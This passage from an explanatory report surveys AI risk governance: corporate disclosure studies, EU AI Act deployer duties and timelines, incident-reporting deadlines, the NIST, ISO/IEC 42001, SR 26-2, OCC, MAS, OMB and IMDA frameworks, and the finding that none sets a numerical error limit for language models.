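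Companies' public documents are less encouraging. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched annual reports and other documents from 200 of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample included the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, and the paper estimates that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Only 18 of the top 100 acknowledged that AI systems may perform unreliably, and only 16 that they may produce false information.

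Such disclosures are a poor measure of what companies do. A company can manage its AI carefully and publish nothing, perhaps to avoid helping competitors or inviting criticism, or it can publish a paragraph about responsible AI without having a register, limits or a way to stop a model. In the same documents, 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one step to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a step without acknowledging any of those risks. Companies seldom explained which risk a step was meant to address.

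Saeri and colleagues emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 of the 173 that received the message replied. The researchers think they probably underestimated how much risk management companies do. Their figures are best read as a measure of how little an investor or customer can find out about it.

### Does any structure reduce failures?

No published study appears to have tested whether central approval, independent decisions by each unit, or a mix of the two leads to the fewest AI failures. Schneider and colleagues reviewed research on generative AI governance up to the start of 2026 and found little work even on who should hold decision rights.

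The closest available figures do not measure coordination itself. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and rated the maturity of their AI practices. Those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without it. But governance is one of the five areas that make up the rating, so having a clear owner probably raises the score almost by definition. Well-run organisations may also be more likely to appoint an owner. McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, but this figure depends on how well organisations look for incidents.

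Van der Meulen and colleagues cite earlier MIT CISR research on minimum viable policy, in which a few basic principles replace detailed rules. Organisations that were good at this took half as long, on average, to settle complex questions, and their teams spotted new opportunities three times as often as teams elsewhere. A company could improve on both measures while making more mistakes.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 68% of the organisations in IBM's latest study of data breaches had no AI governance policy in place, including 33% that were still writing one. This is not evidence that a policy prevents breaches, because the study included only organisations that had been breached. If 68% of organisations without a breach also lacked a policy, having a policy would make no difference to the risk of a breach.

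A group with 50 business units could test whether a common register and stop rule reduce errors by introducing them in 25 randomly chosen units and waiting a year before extending them to the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.5%, it would need to check about 10,800 outputs from each half of the units, or roughly 430 per unit. It would need more if outputs from the same unit tend to share the same faults. Incident reports would be a poor measure of the effect, because the new rules would probably increase reporting.

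## What do laws, standards and supervisors require?

The insurer chose its own error limits, reviewers and register. Where it operates and what its models do determine how much of this the law would have required. The EU AI Act is binding, but its main rules on accuracy and human oversight cover only the uses it classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027. Most other documents that organisations consult are voluntary frameworks or supervisors' guidance, and ignoring them is not in itself an offence.

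### The EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes deployers from providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The Act's main rules on reliability apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems with a purpose listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review, the areas on that list include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

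The Act leaves the choice of error limit to the provider. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires them to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a credit-assessment tool would therefore get an accuracy figure, but it would be based on the provider's test cases, which may differ from the bank's own applicants.

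Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model's advice contained errors. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This is the closest the Act comes to a fixed review rule, but it does not specify how many errors the reviewers should catch.

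*Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes in full, lists deployers' own duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximums for smaller companies.

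Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff and sets no minimum review time or maximum workload. Even so, if the rules covered the insurer's summaries, the insurer would struggle to argue that a handler with 45 seconds for each summary had adequate support.

The article also barely covers coordination inside a company. The warnings it requires go to the provider and the authorities, so a claims team could send all of them without telling customer service, which might be using the same faulty model.

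Drafting emails, summarising meetings, writing code and answering customers' general questions are not normally high-risk uses. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but it does not list home insurance claims. The insurer's summaries and chatbot are therefore probably outside the high-risk rules.

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on what it is for. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. It recommends an approved note explaining why each system is or is not high-risk. The insurer has reason to write one because claims routing is among the article's examples, and it would take an hour or two.

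Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and providers that rely on it must document their reasoning.

Staff can also move a tool into the high-risk category. If an HR manager starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer has changed the system's purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. These duties include testing and technical documentation, and are much heavier than a deployer's.

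The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
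| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

In addition, if a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules for it take effect, those rules apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. A company could therefore use an old recruitment tool for years without meeting Article 26, while a competitor with a newer, perhaps more accurate tool has to comply.

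The literacy duty covers every deployer, whatever the risk. Since the Omnibus softened it, deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new compliance task from August 2026. Under one of the transparency duties, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives organisations a reason to have a person check text, but the Act sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

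Other law still applies to uses outside the high-risk rules. In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on how insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. In it, EIOPA tells national supervisors to expect governance in proportion to the risk, including human oversight and attention to accuracy. The opinion is probably more relevant to the insurer's claims team than Article 26 is, but it sets no error limit either.

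### How soon an organisation must report a failure

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2025) explains. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the reporting duty.

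The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer waits 12 days to tell the provider, the provider could therefore have only three days to report.

On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 73 is in the ninth. However, it concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

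Data protection and financial law set shorter deadlines that already apply. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) describes the 36-hour rule for American banks.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system, EU AI Act | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
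| Breach of personal data, EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Major IT incident, EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Bank, insurer or other financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Serious breach at a US bank | The bank | 36 hours |

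In the EU, if the insurer's model omits a safety warning and a letter reveals a customer's new address to her violent partner, the insurer has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. The insurer must also warn the customer without undue delay. If the software team's agent takes down the system that pays claims, the insurer may have only hours to send a first notice. The chatbot's wrong answer about a burst pipe would probably trigger none of these deadlines, even if it misled 64 customers.

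An incident process that only separates AI failures from other failures would therefore be of little use to the lawyers. The insurer's first report form should record whether personal data went to the wrong person and whether a service stopped, because these facts determine which deadline applies.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the system's purpose and context, *measure* covers testing, and *manage* covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds.

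NIST defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It says its framework can help organisations prioritise risks but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, because the acceptable level depends on the context and the use. Organisations should follow any criteria that a law or industry guideline already sets, and otherwise define and document a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can take resources away from the most serious problems.

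The framework includes measures that would help the insurer coordinate its teams, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, defining roles for human oversight, having a way to deactivate a system, and telling affected people about incidents. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using it until they can manage that risk.

NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, applies the framework to 12 risks, including "confabulation", its word for confidently stated false content. The profile suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds before approving a system, which is useful because they then decide what is acceptable before they see the test results. But a company could follow this suggestion with a threshold as low as 70% accuracy for a medical chatbot. A customer or regulator who hears that a company "uses the NIST framework" should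 therefore ask to see its thresholds and latest results.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. It then assesses its risks and the effects of its systems on people, chooses controls, audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify including or excluding each one.

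The standard is voluntary, although a customer can make it a condition of a contract. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows an outside body to certify an organisation. Auditors examine documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

A certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation had a working process when the auditors visited, but it doesn't show that a particular model is accurate. The insurer might well pass the audit if it allowed errors in 6% of its summaries, measured the rate every month and always acted when it rose above that limit. A competitor with an error rate of 1% would fail if it kept no records.

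A buyer should also check which activities the certificate covers. An organisation can limit the scope to one department or product, so a certificate for the insurer's software team would not cover claims. Similarly, the vendor's certificate covers how the vendor manages its own work, and the vendor can't know that the insurer's search tool drops exclusions.

### American banks and the rules that stopped short of language models

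Banks had a head start on most other deployers because they had managed the risks of statistical models for years. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. To follow it, large banks built departments that kept inventories of models, validated each model before use, monitored it afterwards and compared its predictions with outcomes. The guidance also popularised "effective challenge", or critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change.

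For example, a bank's model might predict that 2% of a group of borrowers will default over the next year. If 4% default, the error may exceed the limit the bank set, and the bank would then recalibrate or replace the model.

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps most of SR 11-7's practices but gives banks more freedom to vary them with the risk, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It refers to each bank's "established performance thresholds" but suggests no figures. It also advises banks to consider risk in aggregate, including cases where several models rely on the same data or assumptions. That advice would suit an organisation whose teams share one language model.

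But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators add that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI has a limited effect on enforcement, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Stanley (2026) therefore argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI.

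Because of the exclusion, a bank has to decide for itself whether to validate a language model before first use, how independent the validators should be, and which changes require a new test. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The ISACA members who did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm presumably could not.

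Banks can reuse some of the old practices without much change. Inventories and effective challenge work as well for chatbots as for credit models. Comparing predictions with outcomes is much harder to transfer. Banks eventually learn from defaults that a credit model was wrong, but no later event shows that a summary left out a fact, so somebody has to check the summary against the file. A bank also can't recalibrate a vendor's language model as it would its own credit model, but it can change the prompt, add a check or stop using the model.

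### What examiners have done since

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the April guidance, said the regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

By June, bank regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State attorneys general meanwhile urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year (Pape, *AGs warn Congress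 that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a term from a recent executive order and covers what the agency previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank would handle a chatbot's wrong answers under its existing limits for operational or compliance risk.

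Under the framework, risk depends on consequences and on how much a system can do by itself, not on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The insurer's software agent and its claims summaries differ in the same way.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, what it can access and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes prior review from live monitoring, and the choice between them may depend on consequences, reversibility and volume. A bank may set its thresholds according to the consequences and the expected variation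 in results. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026), the OCC says that its framework creates no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. It would still be sensible for a bank to read it, because examiners may draw questions from it. Regulatory pressure is also unlikely to ease soon. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

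### Singapore's financial guidance

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, MAS, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that, unlike SR 26-2, explicitly include generative AI and agents. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, with expectations that vary with size and risk.

Under the proposal, each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The board and senior managers would be responsible for oversight. Controls would cover the whole life of a system, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and changes. An institution that uses AI widely would also need a way to coordinate these controls across its departments.

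MAS guidelines are not legally binding like a statute, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and MAS proposed a 12-month transition after it issues the final version, so institutions would not have to meet the guidelines in full before 2027.

An American bank and a Singaporean one could easily have the same inventory, tests and reviewers, but only the Singaporean bank would know in advance that its regulator, MAS, expects them for a language model. Both MAS and the American regulators would let the bank choose its own error limits.

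### US federal agencies and AI agents

American federal agencies have firmer obligations than American companies. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, such as a decision about benefits. The memorandum exempts national security systems.

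For these uses, agencies had a year to put in place pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight with a fail-safe, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must record the waiver and report it to OMB. The insurer's written exceptions work similarly.

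The definition is open to interpretation. A model's summary of a benefits application is probably not a principal basis for the decision if the official reads the full application and only glances at the summary, but it probably is if she reads only the summary. The same software could therefore move into the high-impact category if an office loses staff and its officials no longer have time to read full applications.

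The memorandum has stronger coordination requirements than most of the other documents. It requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an annual inventory of AI uses, and larger agencies must also have a governance board of senior officials. It sets no error limit. The executive order that prompted the OCC's new terminology may also lead OMB to revise the memorandum.

IMDA's 2026 framework is probably the most specific government document on agents. It is voluntary and applies to organisations in any sector. It advises them to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment, choose which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends dividing responsibility clearly among the organisation's teams and its outside suppliers. An organisation remains accountable for what its agents do, and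 it still has to decide which payments are large enough to need approval.

### Does any of them set an error limit?

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Error limit | Human oversight | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 | Provider chooses thresholds and states accuracy | Trained people who can override and stop the system | Reports to the provider and authorities |
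| NIST framework and profile | Anyone who chooses to use them | Organisation sets its own | Organisation defines the roles | Inventory and incident communication |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Organisation sets its own | Organisation justifies its controls | Within the scope it chooses |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly large US banks; excludes generative and agentic AI | Bank sets its own | Effective challenge | Inventory and aggregate risk |
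| OCC framework | OCC examiners | Bank may set its own by consequence | Prior review or live monitoring | Inventory with named owners |
| MAS proposal | Financial institutions in Singapore | Institution sets its own | In proportion to risk | Inventory and board oversight |
| OMB memorandum | US federal agencies | Agency sets its own | Trained staff, a fail-safe and appeals | Chief AI officer and public inventory |
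| IMDA framework | Any organisation that uses agents, voluntarily | Organisation sets its own | Approval at significant steps | Clear division of responsibility |

None of these laws, standards or supervisory guidelines sets a numerical error limit for language models. They do set other numbers, such as 15 days to report an incident, six months for keeping logs and an asset threshold of $30 billion. Legislators can set one reporting deadline for thousands of organisations, but a single error rate would be too strict for meeting notes or too lax for medication doses.

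Suppose a company let its model be wrong in 20% of decisions that affect customers. The NIST framework would not forbid this. An ISO auditor might question the figure but would mainly check whether the company had justified and followed it. A bank supervisor could call the practice unsafe. From December 2027, an EU authority could argue that a high-risk system with that error rate lacked "appropriate" accuracy. In each case, somebody would have to judge whether 20% was reasonable for that use, and the company's records of how it chose the limit would be important evidence.

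A low error rate also does not protect an organisation from liability to a customer who received a wrong answer. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
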